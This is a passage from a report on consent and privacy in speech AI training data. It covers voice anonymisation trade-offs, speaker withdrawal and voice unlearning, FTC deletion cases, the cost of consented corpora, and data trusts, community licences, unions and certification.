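The evidence against the two best systems is much weaker. The recognition networks' top candidate was right in 0.7% and 0.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for guessing, and their top-50 results were worse than guessing. However, the networks had not been trained on disguised speech, so an informed attacker would probably do better against all five systems.

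The benchmark also shows that the EER alone is not enough. VOXLET and the comparison system built for the test both had EERs of roughly 34%, but VOXLET's top candidate was right four times as often. A builder should therefore test how well someone can search the disguised corpus, as well as how well they can compare two clips.

A mathematical guarantee would be more reassuring than a test against today's attackers. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) describes a method with such a guarantee and reports an EER of up to 41% on the 2024 benchmark. The guarantee limits what the voice representation can reveal but does not cover the speaker's choice of words.

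### What anonymisation costs

Systems that hide the voice best tend to remove other things developers want. The table shows results from the 2024 challenge, whose organisers published their full analysis in January 2026. The EERs come from tests against the original attacker, so they overstate how well the systems hide the voice.

| Method | EER | Words a recogniser got wrong | Emotions a classifier got right |
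|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Blending in sounds from other speakers | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Switching at random between two methods | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcribing, then reading the text aloud | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

The emotion test had four categories, so guessing would score 25%. The method in the last row therefore erases almost all the emotion, and the classifier recognised hardly any of the sad clips. That loss matters little for dictation software but would make a corpus unusable for expressive speech.

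Disguising voices causes more word errors in languages other than English. Miao and colleagues tested a system that transcribes speech and regenerates it without the original intonation. The share of wrong words rose from 6% to 31% in German and from 4% to 16% in Spanish. The EER was about 46% in French, Spanish and German but only 23% in English. This gap may reflect a weaker attacker rather than a better disguise, because the attacking model was trained mainly on voice-converted English.

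Neither benchmark measures what happens to accents. A system that passes only text to the generator will replace a Glasgow accent with whatever accent the generator produces. A recogniser trained on the result would have no Glaswegian speech to learn from, although its developer might believe the corpus included it. The builder should test for this by comparing error rates for each accent before and after anonymisation.

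The word error rates also come from a recogniser trained on ordinary speech, so they measure how well existing software transcribes the disguised clips, not how well a new model learns from them. The builder of the small corpus could measure the learning by training two small models, one on each version of the same 100 hours, and testing both on ordinary recordings.

Anonymisation is riskier for the large corpus. The challenge used clean recordings of one person at a time, mostly reading aloud. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, these methods do not yet transfer directly to conversations in which people talk over each other, and anonymising noisy, spontaneous speech can distort the words.

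### Synthetic speech and whose voices it uses

A builder could use synthetic speech instead of recording people, but the speech generator is still trained on recordings of real speakers. Many generators also need a clip of a real person to set the voice.

Anonymisation raises the same issue, since the replacement voice may belong to a real person. LiveAnon gives every speaker the voice of one person from a public research collection. An entry in the 2024 challenge picked its replacement voices from VoxCeleb, so a builder who used it would protect the paid speakers by using the voices of celebrities who had not consented. An artificial embedding reduces this problem, but the model that generates it is also trained on real voices.

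Suppose the builder of the large corpus replaces all 500,000 hours with synthetic speech in the voices of 400 people (an invented figure) who have signed releases. Collecting 400 consent forms is easy, but the model would be trained on 400 voices instead of 500,000, and each would account for 1,250 hours. If one person withdrew, the builder would have to delete and replace all 1,250 hours. The consent forms also would not cover the people whose recordings trained the generator, so the builder should ask its supplier about them.

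Synthetic speech is most useful for filling specific gaps, such as rare words or place names. It can also replace recordings that the builder can't release, as in the test of children's speech described earlier.

### Following one withdrawal request

Suppose a speaker in the small corpus emails on 1 June 2028 to withdraw. She recorded 30 minutes and agreed to transcription, speech generation and public release. The builder has already trained a transcription model and a speech generator, and has published the generator's weights.

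If she is in Europe, the GDPR lets her withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawing does not make the earlier training unlawful, but the builder must erase her data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. BIPA contains no general right to withdraw, so an Illinois speaker would mainly depend on the terms of the consent form.

The builder looks up the speaker's number, blocks new training jobs from reading her files, and then deletes the original session recordings, the 180 clips and their transcripts. Backups may take longer to expire. The builder needs to keep a short list of withdrawn speaker numbers, because restoring an old backup would otherwise bring her recordings back.

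**Embeddings and other derived data.** When a speaker withdraws, her speaker embedding, audio tokens and any separated tracks must also be deleted, along with any synthetic speech that used one of her clips as the voice sample. Stable identifiers, like those planned for Emilia2, make this data easier to find.

Anonymised copies are harder to delete. If the builder destroyed the link between her name and the disguised clips, it can't tell which ones are hers. *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking* (2026) proposes hiding a signal in the disguised audio so that an authorised party can trace it back to the speaker. This would help with withdrawals, but anyone who obtained the means to read the signal could identify the speakers, so the builder could no longer call the clips anonymous.

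When a speaker withdraws, the builder should ask every company that received her recordings to delete them and confirm in writing. The GDPR requires the builder to notify recipients unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Its contracts with them should require them to pass the request on. If strangers have downloaded copies, the builder can do little more than take down its own copy and publish a removal notice listing her clip numbers.

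**Model checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Going back to one from before the model encountered her voice sounds like an easy solution, but few such checkpoints exist. If the training software shuffles 720,000 clips that include 180 of hers, the first of hers will on average appear after about

720,000 / 181 ≈ 4,000 clips

That is less than 1% of the way through the first pass over the data, so almost every useful checkpoint will have been trained on her recordings.

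After releasing a model's weights, the builder can withdraw the download and publish a new version without her recordings. People who already have the old weights can keep running them, and a licence that requires updates is difficult to enforce against someone the builder can't identify.

### Retraining without the speaker

Retraining from scratch removes a speaker's influence completely, as long as the builder has also removed her from every earlier model that the new one starts from. Her recordings are only 0.025% of the small corpus, so retraining for each withdrawal would be wasteful. It is more practical to collect requests and leave those speakers' recordings out of the next scheduled version. The builder should tell speakers the date of that version and retire the old one when the new one is released.

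Retraining a speech generator without a speaker's recordings does much less to prevent imitation than the speaker probably hopes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained a generator on 50,000 hours of audiobooks, then trained another from scratch without the recordings of ten of the readers. They gave both models short samples of those ten voices and measured how closely the copies matched, using the cosine similarity of speaker embeddings. The retrained model copied the voices almost as well as the original, with an average similarity of 0.687 compared with 0.708.

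### Teaching a generator not to copy someone

Speaker unlearning tackles the copying directly. The method that Kim and colleagues developed relies on the fact that their generator speaks in a random voice when it receives text but no voice sample. For each clip of a withdrawn speaker, the original model first reads the text in a random voice. The team then trains the new model to produce that random version whenever it receives the withdrawn speaker's sample. It continues normal training on everyone else so that the model does not forget how to copy them:

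total loss = 0.2 × loss on other speakers + 0.8 × loss on withdrawn speakers

The generated speech's similarity to the ten withdrawn speakers fell to 0.169, about the level of two unrelated people. Listeners' average similarity rating also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28. The model copied other people almost as well as before, with similarity falling from 0.649 to 0.631. Simpler methods failed, including one that pushed the model away from the withdrawn speakers' voices but made 47% of the words unintelligible to a speech recogniser.

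This is a strong result for ten people in one model. It is "unlearning" in an unusual sense, because a model that had never used the recordings would still copy these voices. The method teaches the generator a new response to a particular voice, and it also worked on a person who was not in the training data. The experiment does not show that the weights lost every trace of the recordings.

The method also requires the developer to train on the withdrawn speaker's recordings again to make the model stop copying her. If she has asked for their immediate deletion, the developer needs her permission to keep them a little longer. The finished model must also distinguish her voice from others, so an outsider who tries many voices might discover that she asked for removal. Kim and colleagues warn that the model may fail to copy other people who sound like her.

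*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents TruS, a method that requires no retraining. TruS changes the model's internal activity during speech generation to suppress the features that make the output sound like a listed person. The paper reports that it works for people inside and outside the training data. TruS takes less computation than retraining and is easier to extend to new requests, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without TruS.

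### Blocking the output

A company that runs its generator as an online service can also check each clip against the voices of people who have opted out before releasing it. Software computes an embedding of the generated speech and compares it with their stored embeddings. This doesn't change the model, and it requires the company to keep a voiceprint of everyone who has opted out.

BIPA's release requirement and three-year limit would apply to that voiceprint, so the protection would lapse in Illinois unless she renewed it. Some people would reasonably refuse to hand over a voiceprint for this purpose.

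False matches limit the size of the list. Suppose 1,000 people have opted out and the false match rate is 0.1% for each comparison. If the comparisons were independent, the share of innocent clips that the filter blocked would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To block only about 1% of them, the company would need a false match rate of 0.001%, but a threshold that strict would let more real copies through. Blocking is therefore more practical for a few well-known voices than for everyone in a large corpus. Requiring customers to prove that a sample is their own voice, as Google does, protects people without needing a list.

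### The Alexa case and other deletion orders

Regulators have ordered companies to delete voice recordings, voiceprints and trained models, but usually because the company had collected or kept the data illegally. A speaker who gave valid consent and later withdrew it is in a weaker position.

In May 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over Alexa. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and that when parents asked for deletion, it failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. The settlement required Amazon to delete certain recordings and inactive child accounts, and barred it from using voice data covered by a deletion request to create or improve its models. It did not require Amazon to destroy the speech models it had already trained.

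On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home camera company, which did have to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. This followed the example of the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' pictures. Both companies agreed to these terms, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed them.

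The closest case about voices came in 2019, when the UK's data protection regulator ordered the tax authority, HMRC, to delete the voiceprints of about five million callers who had not given explicit consent. HMRC could comply by deleting records from a database, which is much simpler than removing voices from a model.

The Illinois journalists want to go further than the Alexa settlement. Loevy & Loevy ask the court to make Meta destroy or retrain its models and identify the sources of its voice training data, and to extend the order to commercial products built on those models. Everalbum provides a precedent for deleting a model along with the data. But Everalbum's models were built to recognise faces, whereas nobody has yet shown that Meta's models contain voiceprints. A judge might also prefer to award damages rather than order the destruction of products that many people use.

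If the journalists win, retraining would deprive Meta of the benefit of recordings it had no right to use and might deter other developers, but it would not protect the journalists' voices from imitation. The generator that Kim and colleagues retrained used the design of Voicebox, one of the models named in the complaint, and retraining it had little effect on copying. To prevent copying, the journalists would need an order restricting what the models generate.

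### What a developer can promise

The consent form should describe only withdrawal steps that the developer can carry out. The wording below assumes the developer has the records and contracts described above.

| Stage at which the speaker withdraws | What the developer can truthfully promise | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | "We will delete your recordings and everything we made from them." | Immediate removal from every backup |
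| After anonymisation | "Your voice will be harder to recognise. We can delete the disguised clips if we have kept a link to you." | That nobody will ever identify her |
| After sharing with named companies | "We will tell each company to delete your recordings, and tell you which ones confirm." | That every copy is gone |
| After public release | "We will remove our copy and publish a removal notice." | That people who downloaded the recordings will delete them |
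| After training a model that we keep in-house | "We will leave you out of the next version and retire this one by the date on this form." | That the current model has forgotten her |
| After launching a speech generator that we host | "We will try to stop it copying your voice. This may require keeping a sample, which you can refuse." | That it will catch every imitation |
| After releasing the weights | "We will leave you out of future releases." | That anyone will stop using the old weights, or that no other generator can copy her |

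## Testing whether consent can reach the scale of large speech models

Promises about deletion and withdrawal only help people whom developers have asked for consent. Asking 4,000 paid speakers is easy, but developers train the largest speech models on far more speech than anyone is known to have collected with consent. Whether they could close that gap depends on how much it costs to ask people and how many hours of speech a good model needs.

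### Training hours and consented hours

*MiMo-Audio* (2025), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports the most training data, "hundreds of millions of hours" of audio gathered in the wild, meaning recordings that people made for other purposes. A hundred million hours would take more than 11,000 years to play. *ConvexLLM* (2026) lists the hours that other developers report, including about 13 million for Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio. Speech generators tend to use less. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) gives over 2 million hours in 30 languages, and *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists about 5 million for Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS.

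Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer collection, had 38,932 hours of recordings in 289 languages in December 2025, of which other volunteers had checked 25,886, according to its *Release live*. The largest paid project covered here, African Next Voices, recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*.

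| Model or collection | Hours | Compared with Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | Over 100 million | Over 2,500 times |
| Kimi-Audio | About 13 million | 330 times |
| Qwen3-TTS | About 5 million | 130 times |
| VoxCPM2 | Over 2 million | 51 times |
| The invented large corpus | 500,000 | 13 times |
| Common Voice | 38,932 | |
| African Next Voices | 9,000 | A quarter |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some developers count only one stage of training, but the gap is far too large for that difference to explain. The gap is even wider within one language. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 3,766 hours of English from 99,724 people, or just over two minutes each. The Mozilla Common Voice datasheet for Catalan lists slightly more, 3,891 hours, from 36,911 people, so how enthusiastic a language's speakers are can matter more than how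 many of them there are.

Volunteers can also record speech quickly. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) report in *From Scarcity to Scale* that Common Voice's Pashto collection grew from an hour and a half in mid-2023 to 2,769 hours in 2025, although volunteers had validated only 976 of them. But Common Voice as a whole grew by about 3,000 hours in the last quarter of 2025, and Mozilla Common Voice reported only 598 more hours of read speech in its June 2026 release. Even at the faster of these rates, Common Voice would need more than 160 years to reach 2 million hours.

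### What an hour of speech costs

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Kenya that collected 3,005 hours of speech in five languages from 4,677 people, who used a phone app to read sentences aloud or talk about questions and pictures. Everyone gave informed consent before using the app. The paper reports pay in unusual detail. Speakers earned about $16 for each hour of recordings that passed review, transcribers earned $38 an hour, and people who reviewed the transcripts earned $27.

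It is unclear whether the transcribers' rate was for an hour of audio or an hour of work. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) found that one hour of corrected speech in Bambara, a language of Mali, took about 30 hours of labour under ideal conditions. If the rate was $38 per hour of work, each hour of audio would cost $1,140 at that pace instead of $38. Transcription can also fall far behind recording. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes an African collection with more than 11,000 hours of speech, of which about 1,250 had transcripts.

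Speakers in Nigeria earned more than those in Kenya. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports paying each participant $15 to record about 250 sentences. If the sentences averaged six seconds, as the Kenyan ones did, that is roughly $36 per hour of recorded speech.

A whole project costs much more than the speakers' fees. African Next Voices had a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, which works out at $244 per recorded hour:

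$2,200,000 / 9,000 ≈ $244

Meta also contributed money, according to The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025), so the true figure is higher. If the Kenyan recordings are part of this project, as they appear to be, speakers there received about 7% of the average cost of an hour. Doubling their pay would therefore raise the total by only about 7%. Most of the rest presumably went on staff, transcription, software and fieldwork.

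Some of the fieldwork was needed to win people's trust. Many participants in Kenya were uncomfortable giving their identity and phone numbers, which the project needed to pay them. Some people were also sceptical at first about the project's aims and payment schedule, and many expected cash as soon as they finished recording. Wanzare and colleagues relied on respected local people to recruit speakers and answer their questions. Replacing these recruiters with an online form would save money but would probably lose some speakers.

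### Asking the speakers in the large corpus

The builder of the large corpus could instead try to get consent for the recordings it already has. This example assumes that the builder can reach 40% of the 500,000 speakers and that 25% of those agree.

500,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 50,000 speakers

That is 10% of the speakers, and 50,000 hours if everyone speaks for the same amount of time. But podcast hosts speak for more hours than their guests and are easier to find. Suppose 25,000 hosts account for half the corpus, at ten hours each, and the builder can reach 80% of them. If the overall rates stay the same, about 74,000 hours remain.

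A much smaller share of conversations than of single-speaker recordings remains usable, because a spoken-dialogue model needs both sides. If each speaker independently has a 10% chance of staying in the corpus, both stay in only 1% of two-person conversations.

The paperwork is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. If all 500,000 speakers signed a release and each one took five minutes to handle, the work would take

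500,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 41,700 staff hours

That would be a year of work for 23 people. At $30 an hour (another invented figure), the work would cost $1.25 million, or $2.50 per release.

Finding the speakers is the main expense. If staff spent 20 minutes looking for each speaker, the search would take about 167,000 hours and cost $5 million. That is $100 for each of the 50,000 hours of audio that remain, less than half the African Next Voices price. Asking existing speakers for consent could therefore be cheaper than recording new ones, at least before the builder pays the existing speakers.

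But the search also reduces privacy. To write to an unnamed guest, the builder has to identify her, and then holds her name alongside her voice. That link makes a recording riskier to hold in Illinois, and the builder has created it even for people who refuse or never reply. The builder should delete their names and recordings together, and should not use voice matching to find anyone.

### Recording a new corpus

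The next table shows what a new corpus would cost at the African Next Voices rate and at ten times that rate, to allow roughly for higher wages elsewhere.

| Hours | At $244 an hour | At $2,440 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| 50,000 | $12 million | $122 million |
| 500,000 | $122 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2 million | $488 million | $4.9 billion |
| 100 million | $24 billion | $244 billion |

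Some of this cost would be for human transcription, so a builder working in English, which software already transcribes well, could pay less. But a project a hundred times larger than the Kenyan one might struggle to find enough speakers at the same price.

Whether a developer can afford to get consent depends heavily on whether it needs 50,000 hours of recordings or 100 million. A large company could easily afford 50,000 consented hours. At the lower rate, they would cost about $10 million, which is also the lowest estimate of the builder's liability in Illinois. A university would need a large grant to pay for them, and nobody is likely to pay for 100 million hours.

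New recordings of paid speakers whose identity the builder has checked are also more likely than scraped recordings to contain real human speech. So much synthetic speech is now online that *EMILIA2* used a classifier to flag it in Chinese and English.

### How many hours a transcription model needs

A developer can adapt an existing speech model with little new speech. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and tested each version on the same 1,000 recordings.

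| Hours of Kinyarwanda | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.2% |
| 1,400 | 7.1% |

The first 50 hours removed almost three-quarters of the errors, and the next 1,350 removed fewer than half of those left. At $244 an hour, 50 hours cost about $12,000, which a small community organisation might be able to raise.

These were clean recordings of one person at a time, and other tests are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) also fine-tuned Whisper on Kinyarwanda, but the model still got 32% of words wrong with 200 hours of recordings. For Ewe, spoken in Ghana and Togo, the error rate stayed above 30% even with 100 hours. Transcript quality matters too. Akera and colleagues traced 39% of a Kikuyu model's worst results to noisy or unclear reference transcripts.

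A bigger problem with using these results as an argument for consent is that a community can record 50 hours with everyone's consent and still depend on millions of hours from people whom nobody asked. The version of Whisper that Akera and colleagues started from had already learned from about 5 million hours of audio, much of it from the internet. *ConvexLLM* has the same limitation. It adapted a spoken-language model with at most 271,000 hours of audio and outscored Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio on a test of spoken questions and instructions, but it was built on Whisper's encoder.

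### How many hours a speech generator needs

Training speech generators on more hours of recordings does not reliably produce better speech. Kim and colleagues compared recent models on a standard English test, in which each model reads sentences in the voice of a sample recording. Speech recognition software counts the wrong words, and other software measures how closely the voice matches the sample. Real recordings of people score 2.14% for word errors and 0.734 for voice similarity.

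| Generator | Training hours | Words wrong | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | About 5 million | 1.46% | 0.715 |
| CosyVoice 3 (larger version) | About 1 million | 2.21% | 0.720 |
| Raon-OpenTTS (larger version) | 510,000 | 1.78% | 0.749 |
| Llasa | 250,000 | 3.63% | 0.581 |
| Index-TTS 2 | 55,000 | 2.18% | 0.709 |

Index-TTS 2 did about as well as CosyVoice 3 with around a twentieth of the data. It was trained on 55,000 hours, close to the 50,000 that would remain of the large corpus after the builder had asked everyone for consent. The models differ in size and design, so this doesn't prove that those 50,000 hours would be enough, but it does show that a corpus of that size can train a competitive generator, at least for reading English sentences.

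Kim and colleagues also ran more controlled tests with smaller models of a single design, and variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than quantity. Average voice similarity rose from 0.558 to 0.605 when they replaced 47,000 hours from the first Emilia dataset with the same amount from many sources. Adding 335,000 hours of YouTube recordings to a 280,000-hour collection raised it only from 0.590 to 0.610 and made errors more common when the voice sample was noisy.

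Removing the worst 15% of the clips, judged by their sound quality, transcripts and amount of speech, gave the best overall results. Removing the worst half gave results no better or worse than removing none. But a developer who asks for consent can't choose which clips to lose, and refusals are as likely to remove good recordings as bad ones.

More than half of the original Raon-OpenTTS collection comes from YouTube videos under a Creative Commons licence, which, as with podcasts, does not include the guests' permission. Raon-OpenTTS is sometimes treated as a model of ethical data because its developers publish their sources for anyone to inspect, but publishing sources does not establish that the speakers consented.

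### Who would be missing

A model trained on a smaller corpus could work well on average and still fail particular groups. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 studies of bias in speech software. Speech recognisers make more errors with African American English and many regional dialects, and voice assistants often fail people who stutter. Some systems treat a long pause as the end of a turn, so they cut off speakers who need more time.

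If people in these groups are harder to reach or less willing to agree, asking for consent will make the problem worse. Supporters of scraping often make this argument, and it has some merit. But scraping has not solved the problem either, since it also misses people who rarely appear in podcasts.

Paying people to record doesn't guarantee a balanced mix of speakers either. The Kenyan project set quotas for age and sex, but 64% of its contributors had been to college or university and only about 5% were listed as over 40. The age of almost 40% is unknown. The app also failed on some older, cheaper phones, which kept some people from taking part.

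A builder who pays for recordings can at least correct the imbalance. Suppose the 50,000 remaining hours include almost nobody who stutters. Even at $2,440 an hour, recording 200 hours of speech from people who stutter would cost $488,000. Those speakers would need a clear explanation of what the recordings reveal, because a stutter may count as health data.

### Should developers have to ask everyone?

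Supporters of individual consent can argue that it is expensive but possible. In their complaint against Meta, Loevy & Loevy allege that the company "chose speed and scale over compliance" and avoided asking "millions of distinct speakers" because that would have slowed it down. They also cite Meta's contracts with celebrities, but those don't show that it could have found millions of strangers. A better argument is that Meta could have paid for new recordings, since even 500,000 hours at the higher price in the table would cost less than the $1.4 billion it paid to settle with Texas.

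Others think individual consent is unworkable for general-purpose models, and that developers should be free to use public recordings unless someone objects. They can point out that nobody will trace most of the callers to a radio phone-in, and that accurate captions help millions of deaf people. Requiring consent would also favour companies that already have money and users. In Europe, legitimate interest broadly allows this opt-out approach, subject to the balancing test. The approach would not satisfy BIPA where a developer creates voiceprints, because *Zellmer* rejected practical impossibility as an excuse.

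The weakness of an opt-out is that few people would know to use it. Suppose 2% of the speakers in the large corpus learn that they are in it, and 75% of those object, matching the 25% who agree in the earlier calculation:

500,000 × 0.02 × 0.75 = 7,500 people

Only 7,500 people would opt out, but 375,000 would not have agreed if the builder had been able to ask everyone. Some of the 375,000 would have ignored the message without minding much either way, so those who stay in the corpus are not all there against their will. An opt-out counts their silence as consent, which a consent requirement would not allow. Counting silence as consent is much easier to defend for transcription, where the model doesn't reproduce anyone's voice, than for a model that learns to imitate people.

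Technical signals have similar limits. Creative Commons has proposed CC Signals, which people could use to ask developers to release any model trained on a work. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, note that it binds only developers who choose to honour it. The host of a podcast would probably attach the signal, so a guest would again depend on someone else's choice.

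### When consent isn't enough

A third group of critics accepts that people should be asked for consent but doubts that signing a form gives them much control. Perry and colleagues, who study artists' use of AI, distinguish agreeing to training from having a say over the finished model. A contributor may sign a clear, honest form and still have no influence over who adapts or sells the model, or when it is retired.

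Individual consent also can't protect people from each other's decisions. Suppose a developer needs recordings from 100 narrators to build a generator that could replace 1,000. If 100 accept a fee of $5,000, the other 900 lose work even though they never agreed. Each narrator may reasonably take the money, since refusing would not save her job. Lin and colleagues count such displacement as a harm of speech generators, alongside the cloning of actors' voices without permission.

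This is the best reason to let groups negotiate together. But a group can also overrule its members, and many of the people in speech corpora, such as podcast guests, don't belong to any group that could speak for them. The main arrangements differ in whom they help:

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Whom it pays | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Developers who sign its terms | Members, if it charges for access | People in recordings the trust doesn't hold |
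| Community licence | Anyone who uses that dataset | The community or the uploader, not always the speakers | Members who disagree, and speakers in scraped audio |
| Union contract | Companies that sign | Performers who work under it | Non-union actors, guests and callers |
| Certification | Developers who apply for it | Copyright owners who license their recordings | Speakers who don't own their recordings |

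None of them removes the need for individual consent where the law requires it. Belonging to a choir or union, for example, is unlikely by itself to make its officers a member's legally authorised representatives under BIPA.

### The Choral Data Trust

A data trust holds data on behalf of its contributors and decides who may use it. The Serpentine gallery in London set one up for *The Call*, an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. Fifteen British choirs made recordings specifically for training AI. The trust appointed a data steward and drew up its rules with legal advisers. Outside partners could then train models on the recordings.

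This is much better than scraping, because the singers knew what they were recording and why. But according to Perry and colleagues, the choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition. The trust controls the recordings, but its control largely ends once someone has trained a model on them.

Another cooperative, the TRANSFER Data Trust, gives its member artists a vote every quarter and shares out a commission on sales each year. Members can withdraw work from its archive but not from a model already trained on it. A speech trust could reduce this problem by licensing recordings for one named model at a time, for a fixed term, and requiring the developer to retire the model when the term ends. Retirement would be difficult to enforce after the developer had released the model's weights.

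A trust for the large corpus would need elected representatives, because half a million strangers can't meet and argue about the terms the way fifteen choirs can. Most speakers would probably never vote.

### Community licences

Some communities regard their language as shared, so one speaker's permission is not enough for them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018. Its kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, requires users to obtain permission and to use the data in ways that benefit Māori. The benefit is meant for the community, so the licence does not promise each speaker a fee. The licence also has no effect on recordings from elsewhere, such as the Māori speech that OpenAI found online and that enabled Whisper to transcribe the language.

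The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, written with African languages in mind, lets people in developing countries use the data on generous terms but requires companies in richer countries to give something back. A community can therefore help a local start-up without giving the same data to a large foreign company for nothing.

A company that wants recordings of Dholuo, a language spoken in western Kenya, could easily avoid these conditions by downloading other datasets. Mozilla Common Voice offers one Dholuo dataset under this licence and another under CC0, which allows any use. The Kenyan project described earlier has published 723 more hours of Dholuo under a licence that requires only attribution. The project has a separate rule against surveillance and discrimination, but the rule is hard to reconcile with that licence, which allows any use. Lilian Wanzare supervised the restricted dataset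 and led the team that published the 723 hours, so the same researcher may have good reasons to choose different terms for different projects.

Some communities want open data. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes a Peruvian project that planned its collection with a local group and released about 70 hours under CC0. Wider use could help a neglected language, and the group may value that more than control. The speakers should still know that CC0 would let a company use their recordings to train a voice generator.

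Mozilla now runs a marketplace, the Data Collective, that could make stricter terms practical. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced in May that people who upload datasets there can approve or reject each request for access. They will also be able to set a price and keep the whole licence fee. More than 190 organisations have shared over 600 datasets there. However, the fee goes to the uploader, who may not pass it on to the people who spoke, so speakers have reason to ask about this before recording.

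### Collective bargaining by performers

Unions can obtain terms that a single voice actor could not. SAG-AFTRA, the main US performers' union, went on strike against video game companies for almost a year over AI and other issues. The contract its members approved in July 2025 requires companies to obtain consent for digital replicas and to disclose how they use them. Performers can also suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, which stops companies from replacing them with their own replicas.

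A single union negotiation can protect thousands of people at far less cost than negotiating separately for each. Unlike individual consent, it also prevents a developer from responding to a refusal by hiring another union member on worse terms.

The contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it doesn't bind a developer who scrapes dialogue from a finished game. A non-union narrator can still accept a low fee for unlimited use. Bargaining also works best for people whose employers need them, and a caller who once spoke on the radio for two minutes has no work to withhold.

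### Certification

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies generative models whose developers had permission to use their training data. A certificate lets customers choose a model without investigating its data, and it rewards developers who paid for licences. Certification is voluntary, so a developer who scraped its recordings does not have to apply.

Permission here mainly means copyright permission, so a developer who licensed audiobooks from publishers could qualify even if no narrator had agreed to the use of their recordings to train a voice generator. The developer would pay the publishers, and the narrators might receive nothing.

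A useful certificate for speech would therefore have to cover the speakers' releases as well as the copyright licences. The certifier could choose speakers at random, check what each one signed and ask some of them whether they had understood it. The builder of the small corpus could pass this test, but the builder of the large one would fail it even after buying a licence for every podcast.
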